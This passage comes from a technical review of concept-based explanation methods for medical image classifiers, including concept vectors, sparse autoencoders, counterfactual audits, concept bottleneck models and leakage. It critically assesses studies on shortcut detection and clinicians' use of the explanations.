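The second network's AUROC for atelectasis was 0.81 on test images with the same bias and 0.68 on ordinary ones, which suggests that it did rely on the devices. This is good evidence that the method can find a strong shortcut, although the researchers classified the sentences themselves.

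The 13 sentences in the ordinary network are harder to explain. Patients with a collapsed lung often have tubes, so this network may have learned a weaker version of the same shortcut. Nicolson and colleagues say that such results could also come from errors in the map $h$ or from noise in the gradients, and that it is difficult to tell which. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) describes a contest to find faults planted in networks for everyday images. Nicolson and colleagues ranked phrases by the difference between the faulty network and its original, which made the faults stand out, and they found all four secret faults. But a hospital rarely has a clean copy of a product to compare it with.

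### Ranking 20,000 words

*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, by Janizek and colleagues, extends the idea with Visual Concept Ranking (VCR). Large multimodal models accept images and text and reply in words. VCR uses the 20,000 most common English words and a list of dermatological terms to test which visual concepts affect a reply.

The auditor needs a few hundred images but no labels, because a vision-language model called OpenCLIP scores every image for every word. The multimodal model, OpenFlamingo, gets each image with the same prompt, which leads it to complete a sentence with "benign" or "malignant". Software records the model's activations at the end of the prompt. As with an RCV, a regression that predicts a word's scores from these activations gives the vector for that word.

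OpenFlamingo has no logit for melanoma, so Janizek and colleagues use the average log-probability of the word pieces that make up "malignant". A word's importance is how sensitive this value is to the word's vector, averaged over all the images. Unlike a TCAV score, this measure keeps the size of the effect. Testing 20,000 words instead of 500 adds only about 8 seconds to a run of 60 to 90 seconds, because processing the images takes most of the time.

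VCR selects words by repeating the procedure on random resamples of the images and using a t-test to compare each word's mean importance with zero. With 20,000 words, the Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.0000025. Despite the low threshold, the p-value has the same weakness as in TCAV's t-test, because the analyst chooses the number of resamples.

Janizek and colleagues first tested VCR on models they fine-tuned on artificial pictures, such as squares and circles, where they could measure each feature's effect on the output. VCR's importance scores had a correlation with these effects of 0.53 overall and above 0.6 for six of the eight pairs of features. VCR failed on the other two, top versus bottom and left versus right. For hollow and filled shapes, the words the team had expected were not significant, so they used "loops" and "spots", which were at the top of the ranking.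 Choosing the words after seeing the results makes VCR look better than it would in a real audit, where nobody knows the right answer.

In a second test, one feature appeared mostly in negative pictures during training but mostly in positive ones in the audit set. VCR gave it a negative importance 92% of the time. Correlating OpenCLIP's scores with the model's outputs, much like an audit with MONET, gave it one only 18% of the time. The team assumed from the training data that a negative importance was correct, but another feature predicted the training labels perfectly, so a model could have learned to ignore this one. Even so, the gap is large enough to favour VCR when the audit set differs from the training data.

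Janizek and colleagues then applied VCR to photographs of skin lesions and, in a supplementary experiment, to chest X-rays.

| Words ranked highly | What the top-scoring images showed | Effect on the output | Change made to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tattoo", "purpura/petechiae" | Blue or purple ink from dermatologists | Raises "malignant" | Purple dots drawn on generated skin |
| "Collar", "neck", "teeth" | Faces and necks | Lowers "malignant" | Generated faces compared with plain skin |
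| "Hair" | Scalps | Lowers "malignant" | Generated scalps compared with plain skin |
| "Wiring" (chest X-rays) | Pacemaker wires and electrode leads | Raises "abnormal" | None |

Purpura and petechiae are spots of bleeding under the skin. An auditor who read only the list of words might have thought the model was responding to a clinical finding rather than to ink. OpenCLIP's scores presumably caused the mix-up, since ink and bleeding can both appear as purple marks on skin. Someone has to look at the images behind every important word, and here the researchers did so themselves, already knowing the words.

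In the ink experiment, adding labelled example lesions to the prompt made one OpenFlamingo model more accurate on dark skin and less accurate on light skin. With these examples in the prompt, VCR still ranked the ink words highly for dark skin but no longer did so for light skin. Likewise, drawing four purple dots on generated skin raised the probability of "malignant" in every case except light skin with examples. An audit of a multimodal model therefore applies only to the prompt that the auditor used.

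These interventions are better evidence than a ranking alone, but the generated skin contained no lesions. The paper's discussion nevertheless says that "identical lesions" got lower malignancy predictions on faces and scalps. The experiments show only that the background affects the output when there is no lesion to assess. Testing whether the model would miss a melanoma on the scalp would require placing the same real lesion on different backgrounds.

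### Splitting activations into sparse features

A network can encode more findings than it has activations, so each activation may be involved in many of them. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them without any labels. It is a small network that turns an image's activations $f$ into a longer list of features $z$, most of which should be zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list:

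$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e f + b_e), \qquad \hat{f} = W_d z + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimizes

$$\lVert f - \hat{f} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j$$

The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalizes large feature values, which pushes most of them to zero. Each feature's column $w_j$ in $W_d$ is a direction in activation space, like a CAV without a concept label.

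For example, suppose a layer of a chest X-ray classifier has two activations, and the autoencoder has learned the directions (1, 0) for an enlarged heart, (−0.6, 0.8) for fluid and (0.6, 0.8) for a pacemaker. An X-ray with activations (1.2, 1.6) could show 2 units of pacemaker, or 2.4 units of enlarged heart and 2 of fluid. Both rebuild the activations exactly, but the penalty is $2\lambda$ for the pacemaker and $4.4\lambda$ for the other two, so training favours the pacemaker. This preference for few features makes sense if findings are rare and independent, but sick patients often have several at once, and the autoencoder could represent fluid and an enlarged heart as a pacemaker.

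Researchers have applied the technique to several medical foundation models, which are large networks whose activations other programs reuse. In pathology, *SCALE* (2026) turns 1,536 activations for a small tile of tissue into 12,288 features and treats each one as a candidate concept. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) reports an $R^2$ of up to 0.941 for the rebuilt activations, and 10 features were enough to retain up to 87.8% of the performance on later tasks. These figures are the best results rather than averages, and they measure how much information the features hold. They don't show what a particular diagnostic network relies on. A language model can name the features, but its descriptions need checking too.

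Haque, Sultan and colleagues (2026), in *MEDCONCEPT*, tried to measure how well such names fit. They trained sparse autoencoders on activations from Merlin, a vision-language model for abdominal CT scans. They collected anatomical and disease terms from a medical thesaurus and used ChatGPT to add synonyms, then gave each feature the term whose text vector had the highest cosine similarity with $w_j$. This rule gives every feature a name, even when the best match is poor. Merlin also supplied the text vectors, so any confusion between two findings in Merlin will carry over to the names.

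For each scan, another language model, MedGemma, compared the names of the most active features with the radiologist's report and classified each name as aligned, unaligned or uncertain. The table shows the median share of the top 25 names in each category.

| Collection | Scans | Aligned | Unaligned | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MerlinPlus | 25,494 | About 0.30–0.35 | Most of the rest | Usually below 0.1 |
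| AbdomenAtlas 3.0 | 9,262 | Below 0.1 | Above 0.8 | Low |

The report typically supported about eight of the 25 names in the first collection and fewer than three in the second. Haque and colleagues think differences in the reports partly explain the gap. "Unaligned" includes findings the report doesn't mention, and radiologists often leave out normal or minor ones. This is plausible, but they also trained a separate autoencoder for each collection, using far fewer scans for AbdomenAtlas.

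Even the better result is hard to judge without a baseline, because some terms fit almost any report on an abdominal scan. Comparing each patient's names with another patient's report would show how much agreement to expect by chance. If that also gave 0.30, the names would give no information specific to the patient. MedGemma's verdicts hardly changed when the team varied the randomness of its answers, but the team left a systematic check by clinicians to future work.

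*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* distinguishes causal validity, which corresponds to reliance, from causability, which means that an explanation makes clinical sense to an expert. The alignment scores concern only causability, with a language model in place of the expert. Haque and colleagues did not study a diagnostic output or look for shortcuts.

An auditor could then test whether a diagnosis depends on a feature by subtracting the feature's contribution, $z_j w_j$, from the activations and recomputing the diagnosis. The altered activations might not correspond to any real image, however. *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors* (Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on pairs of collages made from everyday pictures. Removing the shared features from one collage lowered the cosine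 similarity between the two in 91% to 95% of pairs.

Even when concepts are found without a fixed list, naming them can require one. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) matches units inside a skin lesion classifier with a list of expected concepts, which includes shortcuts such as rulers, ink, hair and coloured plasters. A unit that responds to a pink tint could be mislabelled if the list has no suitable term.

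### Generating images that change the prediction

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five skin cancer classifiers, including two smartphone apps, without listing concepts first or using concept vectors. They used counterfactual images, which are versions of a photograph altered to change the classifier's prediction. The journal version is *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

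For each classifier, DeGrave and colleagues trained one image generator on dermoscopic images and another on ordinary clinical photographs. Each generator turns an image into two versions, one that the classifier classifies as benign and one that it classifies as malignant. Comparing the two versions, instead of comparing each with the original, guards against mistaking changes that the generator makes to every image for changes that affect the prediction. They also trained the generators to change only what moves the prediction in the intended direction.

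Two dermatologists then independently examined thousands of these pairs, in random order and without knowing which version was which. They wrote down in their own words every difference they noticed, so the names came from doctors and no vision-language model was involved.

The most common difference was darker pigment in the lesion, which they noted in most pairs. Darker pigment usually led the classifier to rate a lesion as more likely to be malignant, as it would a dermatologist. They also noted hair, brown spots, skin texture and the pinkness of the surrounding skin, which affected the classifiers in different ways. For one classifier, modelled on a competition winner, 42% of the dermoscopic pairs differed in pinkness. ACE would probably have missed this, because a tint covers the whole image rather than one segment.

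The team confirmed the effect of the tint by shifting the colours of 20,260 dermoscopic images and running the classifiers again. Pinker images lowered the output of a classifier called DeepDerm by up to 0.17, making its predictions more benign, but made the predictions of Scanoma, one of the apps, more malignant. Both effects matched those in the generated pairs. This is stronger confirmation than purple dots on empty skin because the images showed real lesions and only the colour changed. But colour was the only attribute the team tested this way. They say no existing technique can reliably add a feature such as an atypical pigment network without changing anything else.

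The evidence for the other attributes depends on the generators, which can mix up different causes. Malignant versions often had darker surrounding skin, and DeGrave and colleagues could not tell whether the classifiers were responding to skin tone or to lighting. How often an attribute appears also doesn't measure its effect, because that frequency depends on how common the attribute is, what the generator tends to change and what the dermatologists notice.

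The audit also required ten generators and a lot of the dermatologists' time, and it could still miss shortcuts that rarely occur in the images, such as adhesive patches, an example DeGrave and colleagues give. An auditor who already suspects that a classifier responds to patches can test this by simply pasting some into a few hundred photographs.

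## Is it better to build the concepts into the network?

Finding concepts in a trained network is hard partly because its training didn't require it to learn any. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named findings, and the image can affect the diagnosis only through those predictions. Researchers tried this around 2009 for recognizing faces and animals, but ordinary deep networks soon became more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived the idea in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), using X-rays of arthritic knees.

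### Ten signs in a knee X-ray

Radiologists grade osteoarthritis of the knee by signs such as a narrowed joint space and bone spurs. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 X-rays for which radiologists had scored ten such signs as well as the overall severity, here from 0 to 3. The first part of their model, $g$, is a deep network that turns an X-ray $x$ into ten numbers, one per sign. The second part, $f$, is a small network that turns those ten numbers into a grade:

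$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

A radiologist can read the ten numbers and overwrite any of them. If the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur, she can set the bone spur number to zero, and $f$ computes a new grade. This needs no example images or gradients, and it shows exactly how the grade depends on the predicted spur.

There are three ways to train the two parts. In an independent bottleneck, $f$ learns from the radiologists' scores for the signs. In a sequential bottleneck, $f$ learns from the predictions of an already trained $g$. A joint bottleneck trains both at once, minimizing the error in the grade plus $\lambda$ times the error in the signs, so a small $\lambda$ can make the model's grade predictions more accurate but its sign predictions less accurate.

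The bottleneck models were at least as accurate as an ordinary network on this task. The typical error (root mean square) was 0.42 grades for the sequential and joint versions, and 0.44 for both the independent version and the ordinary network. The sequential version matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the training data. The bottlenecks also predicted the signs better than linear probes on the ordinary network, with an error of 0.53 compared with 0.68.

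To simulate corrections, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted signs with the radiologists' scores. Correcting two of the ten signs lowered the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. No radiologist worked with the model, and Koh and colleagues say that showing a benefit would take careful human studies.

"Concept Bottleneck Models" also stresses that a correction changes the predicted sign inside the model, not the sign in the knee. The first part of the model, $g$, which predicts the concepts from the image, is still a deep network that nobody can interpret. In a melanoma bottleneck, $g$ might predict "irregular streaks" partly from a ruler in the picture, and the ruler would then affect the diagnosis while being labelled as a clinical sign.

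### Retinopathy tested both ways

Storås and Sundgaard compared TCAV with concept bottleneck models on the same task, using seven public datasets of fundus photographs. Four of the datasets, with 42,374 photographs in total, have grades, and four have outlined lesions. Only FGADR, with 1,842 photographs, has both.

For the TCAV half, the researchers trained DenseNet-121 on the graded photographs and tested six lesion types as concepts. Each concept had 45 positive and 45 negative images, with 20 different negative sets. They balanced the other lesions between positives and negatives, a precaution that many studies omit. They computed scores on 50 test photographs per grade.

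| Grade | Findings with the highest TCAV scores |
|---|---|
| 1 | Microaneurysms |
| 2 | Microvascular abnormalities first, with soft exudates and microaneurysms also near the top |
| 3 | All findings except new vessels |
| 4 | New vessels, followed by hard exudates and haemorrhages |

The grade 2 result is surprising because microvascular abnormalities are mainly a sign of grade 3. Storås and Sundgaard rechecked the data and found that several grade 2 photographs contained them. This is compatible with the international scale, which requires *prominent* abnormalities for grade 3. But these lesions are marked only in FGADR, which supplied 595 of the 7,233 grade 2 photographs, so nobody knows how common they are in the rest.

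They add that the high score may partly explain why the network graded several grade 3 eyes as grade 2. As with the haemorrhage score in the 2018 retinopathy test, checking this would require comparing the sensitivities of the grade 2 and grade 3 logits, here on grade 3 photographs.

The expected results are also less secure than they look. FGADR has only 49 photographs with new vessels, and the study used 45 of them as positive examples. New vessels put an eye in grade 4 by definition, and the study doesn't mention balancing the grades between positives and negatives, so the vector may partly represent "grade 4". Better negatives were available, because most of FGADR's 287 grade 4 photographs have no marked new vessels. The study also tested 24 combinations of finding and grade at a significance threshold of 0.05, apparently without correcting for multiple comparisons. It tested only the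 last block before the output, where scores tend to look decisive anyway.

For the other half, Storås and Sundgaard built sequential bottlenecks from the same architecture, with logistic regression as the second part. They could train the version with all six findings only on FGADR. A second version left out microvascular abnormalities and new vessels, which allowed them to add photographs from the other datasets with outlined lesions. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the accuracies for the five grades, so rare grades count as much as common ones.

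| Network | Accuracy, combined test set | Balanced accuracy, combined | Accuracy, FGADR test set | Balanced accuracy, FGADR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 81.2% | 62.3% | 66.7% | 55.2% |
| Bottleneck, four findings | 71.9% | 44.8% | 52.9% | 51.7% |
| Bottleneck, six findings | 24.8% | 39.9% | 55.0% | 56.0% |

About 68% of the graded photographs show healthy eyes, so a program that always answered "grade 0" would score about 68% on the combined set. The four-finding bottleneck scores barely higher than that. The drop to 24.8% probably has more to do with the training data than with the bottleneck, because only about 5% of FGADR is grade 0 and the model was trained on few healthy eyes. The ordinary network was trained on about 33,900 photographs, while FGADR has about 1,500 for training. Training an ordinary network on FGADR alone would have separated the effect of the data from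 that of the bottleneck.

### What corrections achieved

Storås and Sundgaard then corrected the six-finding bottleneck's wrong predictions on the FGADR test set. They substituted a very high value from the training data where the bottleneck had missed a finding, and a very low value where it had predicted a finding that was absent. Balanced accuracy rose from 56.0% to 59.0%, while plain accuracy fell from 55.0% to 54.0%.

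When they made corrections only on photographs that the model had misclassified, balanced accuracy rose to 69.4% and plain accuracy to 64.6%. This requires knowing which photographs were misclassified, and a doctor who knows that already knows the grade and doesn't need the model to try again. The restriction also prevents corrections from making a correct grade wrong. Without it, the corrections probably made about as many grades wrong as they fixed, roughly a tenth of the test set each way. The 59.0% figure is the closest to clinical use, but even that assumes a doctor who identifies every lesion correctly.

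True information about the lesions could spoil a correct grade, perhaps because the second part of the model had learned from predicted values and now received artificial extremes. Another reason is that six yes-or-no findings don't fully determine the grade. The knee model had a much better list. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found that the ten true signs predict the arthritis grade with an error of only 0.16. Before building a bottleneck, it is worth checking how well the true findings predict the diagnosis. This requires only the labels, not the images.

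### Leakage

Margeloiu and colleagues also trained knee models with a single sign in the bottleneck. Such a model should do no better than someone who knows only the true value of that sign.

| Source of the grade | Error, range over the ten signs |
|---|---|
| True value of one sign | 0.59–0.80 |
| Independent bottleneck with one sign | 0.58–0.79 |
| Sequential bottleneck with one sign | 0.56–0.76 |
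| Joint bottleneck with one sign | 0.44–0.50 |

With one sign, the joint model predicted the grade far better than that sign alone allows, and nearly as well as with all ten signs. Its prediction for the sign must have carried other information about the grade, which is called leakage. This can happen because a radiologist scores a sign on a scale with a few levels, while the model's prediction can take any value in between. Suppose the model outputs 0.90 for a bone spur in a grade 2 knee and 0.95 for one in a grade 3 knee. A reader would take both to mean "spur present", but $f$ can use the difference to separate the grades.

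*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the information that the predicted values $\hat{c}$ give about the diagnosis $y$ beyond the yes-or-no concepts $c$:

$$I(y;\hat{c}\mid c) = H(y\mid c) - H(y\mid \hat{c}, c)$$

Here $H$ is the remaining uncertainty in bits. If half the knees with spurs are grade 2 and half are grade 3, knowing about the spur leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The values 0.90 and 0.95 remove it, so the leakage is 1 bit. Passing only a yes or no to the second part prevents leakage through these values, although *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) indicates that some leakage remains even with binary concepts. A number can also leak information about another finding rather than the diagnosis, which *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) calls inter-concept leakage.

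*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that leakage is easy to miss because it doesn't lower accuracy. But it undermines the main attraction of a bottleneck. A radiologist who changes 0.95 to 1 confirms the spur and unknowingly erases the hint about the grade. In one of Koh and colleagues' joint models, with a very small $\lambda$, correcting the signs made the grades slightly worse. Margeloiu and colleagues think independent training may be the only version that works as intended, and it seems the safest choice for a product that invites doctors to make corrections.

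### Converting a finished network

A post hoc bottleneck keeps a trained network and replaces only its output layer. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, train a CAV $v_i$ for each concept, measure how far an image's activations $a$ lie along each one, and fit a simple linear model to those measurements. With CAVs of unit length, the new logit is

$$b + \sum_i w_i\,(a \cdot v_i) = b + a \cdot \Big(\sum_i w_i v_i\Big)$$

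The method builds a new output layer whose weights must be a mixture of CAVs. As with TCAV, the original training images need no concept labels.

For skin lesions, Yuksekgonul and colleagues used eight concepts from derm7pt, with 50 pairs of images for each. Adding the bottleneck lowered the AUROC for malignancy from 0.963 to 0.947 on HAM10000 and from 0.821 to 0.736 on a set of ISIC images. The second drop is large, although they say the bottleneck matches the original model in both cases. A hybrid version adds back a term computed from all the activations, which recovers most of the loss on the ISIC images and raises the AUROC to 0.801. That term bypasses the bottleneck, so the concept weights no longer account for the whole diagnosis.

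The weights were consistent with the textbooks, with irregular streaks and blue-whitish veils counting as evidence of malignancy. But a vector for "irregular streaks" would also get a large weight if it mostly represented melanoma.

Good accuracy doesn't show that the vectors represent the concepts, either. With 512 activations and 512 random directions, a weighted sum of the directions can almost always reproduce the original output layer exactly. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that fewer directions can suffice, because activations tend to occupy only part of the space. On everyday photographs, bottlenecks with real concepts were only marginally more accurate than those with the same number of random directions. This is much less of a risk with eight directions, but testing eight random ones would have provided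 a useful baseline for the skin lesions.

Schmalwasser and colleagues also trained concept vectors on the artificial shapes of Elements, which looked unlike the target images. The bottleneck still classified every target image correctly. When they replaced its learned output layer with the correct rule for deriving the class from the concepts, accuracy fell to 21%, so the learned layer had been compensating for inaccurate concept values. They suggest training a classifier to distinguish the images used to train the concept vectors from the audited hospital's images by their activations, which requires no concept labels from the hospital. The more easily the classifier separates the two sets, the less the concept vectors can be trusted at that hospital.

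### Has the accuracy gap closed?

The gap has narrowed in pathology. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (Sun, Tessier and colleagues, 2025) describes a concept bottleneck for whole tissue slides, built without concept labels. Each slide is cut into small patches, and a vision-language model scores each patch for phrases such as "enlarged nuclei". One part of the network uses the images to pick the 20 most important patches. A second part adds up the weighted concept scores of those patches to decide between tumour and normal tissue.

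| Model | Accuracy, lymph nodes (Camelyon16) | Accuracy, prostate (PANDA) |
|---|---|---|
| Best of four ordinary models | 93.8% | 93.4% |
| Full concept model | 89.8% | 92.7% |
| Concept part trained alone | 62.3% | 90.0% |

Sun and colleagues call this on par with the best models. That is fair for prostate tissue, and the four-point difference on lymph nodes amounts to about five of the 129 test slides. The last row matters more because it shows that, on lymph nodes, the concepts were of little use until the unrestricted part had selected patches, about 87% of which lay inside the tumour. No concept explains that selection, so the model does much of the diagnostic work outside the bottleneck.

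Methods that do without labels can still require experts. A pathologist had to revise the list of concepts that a language model had drafted, and check sample patches for each one. The vision-language model had, for example, matched "fibrous tissue" with fat cells. *Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) instead proposes labeling only some of the images. It is still unclear whether the gap has closed across medical imaging. It nearly vanished in the knee and prostate results, but elsewhere its size seems to depend on how completely the listed findings determine the diagnosis.

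### Auditing a network already in use

Storås and Sundgaard conclude that TCAV offers the better trade-off between performance and explanation until larger annotated datasets exist. TCAV preserves performance almost by definition, since it doesn't change the network. Their study checked TCAV's explanations only by comparing them with the diagnostic criteria.

An auditor usually has to assess a network that is already in use. A new bottleneck model is a different network, so its concepts don't explain how the existing one grades patients. A post hoc bottleneck is closer because it shares the original's activations, but it has its own output layer. An auditor could still use it as a rough model of the original by checking how often the two agree on individual images, including when they are wrong. Where they disagree, the concept weights don't explain the original's decision.

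Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, bring the idea of corrections to an unchanged network. They train a probe to predict the findings from a layer's activations $z$. When a doctor supplies corrected findings $c'$, software looks for new activations $z'$ that fit them while staying close to the old ones:

$$\min_{z'} \; \lambda\,L\big(q(z'), c'\big) + d(z, z')$$

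Here $q$ is the probe, $L$ is its error, and $d$ is the distance moved. The rest of the network then computes a new diagnosis from $z'$.

Laguna and colleagues tried this on networks that sort chest X-rays into those with and without an abnormal finding, using 13 labels from radiologists' reports as concepts. Whether an X-ray is abnormal follows almost by definition from these labels, so supplying the true ones should help a great deal, but it didn't help in the ordinary network. They suggest that the network may not rely strongly on these findings. The probe may also have found directions other than the ones the network uses, which is a problem with CAVs too. Either way, an auditor who got this result should not tell doctors that the network bases its answers on the listed findings.

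A post hoc bottleneck had an AUROC of 0.801, compared with 0.789 for the ordinary network and 0.765 for an ordinary bottleneck, but corrections to it helped slightly, had no effect or did harm. Fine-tuning the network to respond to corrections made them effective and raised the AUROC to 0.808. However, the fine-tuned network is no longer the one being audited, so a hospital that adopted it would have to test it again.

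## Do concept explanations help clinicians and meet regulators' demands?

Developers, doctors and regulators need different things from an explanation. A developer wants to find a network's faults before it is used on patients. A doctor wants to know whether to believe its answer for a particular patient. A regulator, or a hospital considering buying it, has to decide whether it is safe enough to use.

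A TCAV score is most useful to the developer. Suppose irregular streaks have a score of 0.9 for melanoma. The developer can compare this with the textbook and with the score for rulers, and investigate anything odd. A dermatologist looking at one mole learns very little from the score, because the mole may have no streaks, or may be one of the 10% of images with a negative sensitivity. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) similarly describes concept vectors computed over a dataset as well suited to quality assurance but unsuitable for a diagnostic assistant, which has to explain individual lesions. A class-wide score is more relevant to a regulator, who judges the network as a whole, but there is no agreed score at which a product should fail.

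### A shortcut in endoscopy images

Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, tried several explanation methods on one network and asked doctors about the results. The network, a ResNet152, classifies pictures taken inside the digestive tract as normal or abnormal. Abnormal pictures show polyps (growths on the bowel wall), inflammation and other disease, and normal ones mostly show anatomical landmarks. The team used 9,542 of these pictures and added 1,000 everyday photographs to the normal class, because the network was first trained on such photographs. Early versions responded to black corners and bright reflections, so the team cropped the pictures and adjusted their contrast. The final network was 95.3% accurate on held-out images and 88.0% accurate on 100 images from two other collections.

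Storås and colleagues used TCAV to test two concepts, "polyp" and "instrument". Each concept had 20 pairs of positive and negative example sets, with 45 images in each set. To separate the concepts, the team included instruments in 20 of the positive and 20 of the negative images for "polyp", and included polyps in as many of the images for "instrument". The TCAV score for "polyp" was 1 for the abnormal class in all 20 runs and 0 for the normal class. "Instrument" had no significant effect. The team had expected both results, since all the abnormal test images showed polyps, none of the normal ones did, and instruments appeared in both classes.

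These scores are less informative than they seem. The team tested the last convolutional layer of the ResNet152. Only linear steps follow that layer, so a single run can only give a score of 0 or 1. Polyps would have scored 1 for the abnormal class even if none of the test images had shown a polyp. The result for instruments probably means that some of the 20 vectors gave a score of 1 and others 0, which is not evidence that the network ignores instruments.

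### Concept relevance propagation

The team also used concept relevance propagation (CRP), which builds on a method for tracing a prediction backwards through the network. In its simplest form, the relevance $R_i$ of an activation $a_i$ is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_m a_m w_{mj}}\,R_j$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight connecting it to activation $j$ in the next layer. The calculation starts with the output and gives each activation a share in proportion to what it contributed, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. CRP follows only the relevance that passes through one channel, meaning one of the layer's grids of activations. This gives a heatmap for that channel and a number for its contribution to the prediction.

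CRP assumes that a single channel represents a concept, but Storås and colleagues needed two channels for instruments and two for polyps. For instruments, they used channel 1063 in normal images and channel 682 in abnormal ones. They chose channels by inspecting the heatmaps of the 9 to 12 with the largest average weights in the CAVs, so the choice depended partly on which heatmaps looked right.

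The method was still useful for spotting a possible flaw in the classifier. The instrument channel had positive relevance in normal images, which suggested that the classifier might be treating instruments as a sign of health. To check this, the team cut insertion tubes (the flexible shafts of endoscopes) out of some images and pasted them into others.

| Images | Accuracy before pasting | Accuracy after pasting |
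|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 94.3% | 78.3% |
| Normal | 94.9% | 96.7% |

The number of abnormal images the network classified correctly fell by about a sixth. Some of the tubes may have covered the disease, and a control edit that adds a plain patch instead of a tube would show how much of the drop this explains. But the small rise for normal images is also consistent with the network associating the tube with normal tissue.

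This association appears to come from the training images. The normal class included views of the stomach and rectum in which the doctor bends the tip of the endoscope back, so that the endoscope's own shaft is visible. Doctors use this view to inspect areas they would otherwise miss, so it is important that a network not overlook polyps there.

Storås and colleagues conclude that TCAV has limitations in identifying important concepts, and suggest that its linear classifier may have found the wrong direction. The instrument concept may also have been too broad. They found that instruments marked with the number 20 were associated with the abnormal class, and insertion tubes with the normal class. Suppose tubes activate a channel that raises the normal logit by 0.5 per unit, and marked instruments activate another that lowers it by 0.5. A CAV trained on an equal mixture of both would be about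 (0.71, 0.71), with a sensitivity of 0.71 × 0.5 − 0.71 × 0.5 = 0. Small differences between example sets would then decide the sign, and the test would find no effect even though the network responds to both kinds of instrument. Using separate concepts for tubes and for other instruments, at an earlier layer, would have been a fairer test of TCAV.

### What the gastroenterologists thought

The team sent a nine-question survey to five gastroenterologists, all experienced with endoscopes and familiar with machine learning. They showed the doctors the explanations and asked what they thought of each, which they would prefer and whether they would want more than one. They also asked what the unlabelled prototypes represented. A prototype is a typical image for a group of predictions that CRP explains in a similar way. The doctors largely agreed on the prototypes and recognized most of them as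 medical findings or anatomical landmarks.

| Explanation | Positive | Mixed | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM heatmaps | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| CRP heatmaps | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Maps of prototypes | 4, one of them only for developing models | 0 | 1 |
| Tables of prototypes and concepts | 4, one of them only for developing models | 0 | 1 |

The doctors found Grad-CAM easy to read, but several thought CRP showed too much for clinical use. One wanted Grad-CAM, CRP and TCAV together, and another wanted no explanations during a procedure. Another concern was that a heatmap could lower a doctor's trust in a correct answer by highlighting an area the doctor considers unimportant. Storås and colleagues conclude that the methods are not ready for the clinic but can help developers.

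One doctor thought TCAV was useful for checking whether the network uses the right patterns, and the scores seemed to match what the group expected. This is worrying because the same network was missing disease when a tube was in the image. That was the most important fault the study found, but experts could not see it in the bar chart, which looked right to them.

A systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reports that five gastroenterologists in one study explicitly preferred concept-based explanations to gradient-based ones. If that refers to the study by Storås and colleagues, it doesn't match their results. Five opinions are also too few to rank the methods, and clinicians' opinions can differ from their behaviour. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites research by Gaube and colleagues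 in which clinicians said they were sceptical of AI advice but relied on it in practice.

### Do explanations make doctors more accurate?

The best evidence comes from systems with built-in concepts rather than from TCAV. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues trained a network to predict features such as grey patterns or white lines in a mole, and to diagnose melanoma if it found at least two melanoma features. It named these features and outlined where it had found them. 116 clinicians diagnosed images with the network's diagnosis alone and then with its explanation as well. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with 76 dermatologists, a modified network and eye tracking.

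| | 2024 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy with the diagnosis alone | 72.3% | 79.9% |
| Balanced accuracy with the explanation | 73.2% | 82.7% |
| p-value for the difference | 0.34 | 0.013 |
| Participants who improved | 52 | 34 |
| Participants who got worse | 34 | 20 |
| No change | 30 | 22 |

In the 2024 study, clinicians had a balanced accuracy of 66.2% without help. Most of the benefit came from seeing the classifier's diagnosis. The explanation added less than one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance.

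The 2025 result is more encouraging, but each dermatologist saw 16 images, so the gain of 2.8 points is roughly one extra correct answer for every two dermatologists. They saw the images first with the plain diagnosis and then again with the explanation, so some of the improvement may come from the second look. A control group that saw the images twice without explanations would have shown how much. Among the 25 dermatologists tested with a dedicated eye tracker, the gain was 2.3 points and not significant.

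Chanda and colleagues suggest that the result was better in 2025 because the network was more accurate, participants had fewer other tasks, and they saw only the explanation the network was most confident in. The newer network had an additional output layer for the diagnosis, trained partly on images without feature labels, so the features it displays may not fully account for its diagnosis, even when they help a doctor.

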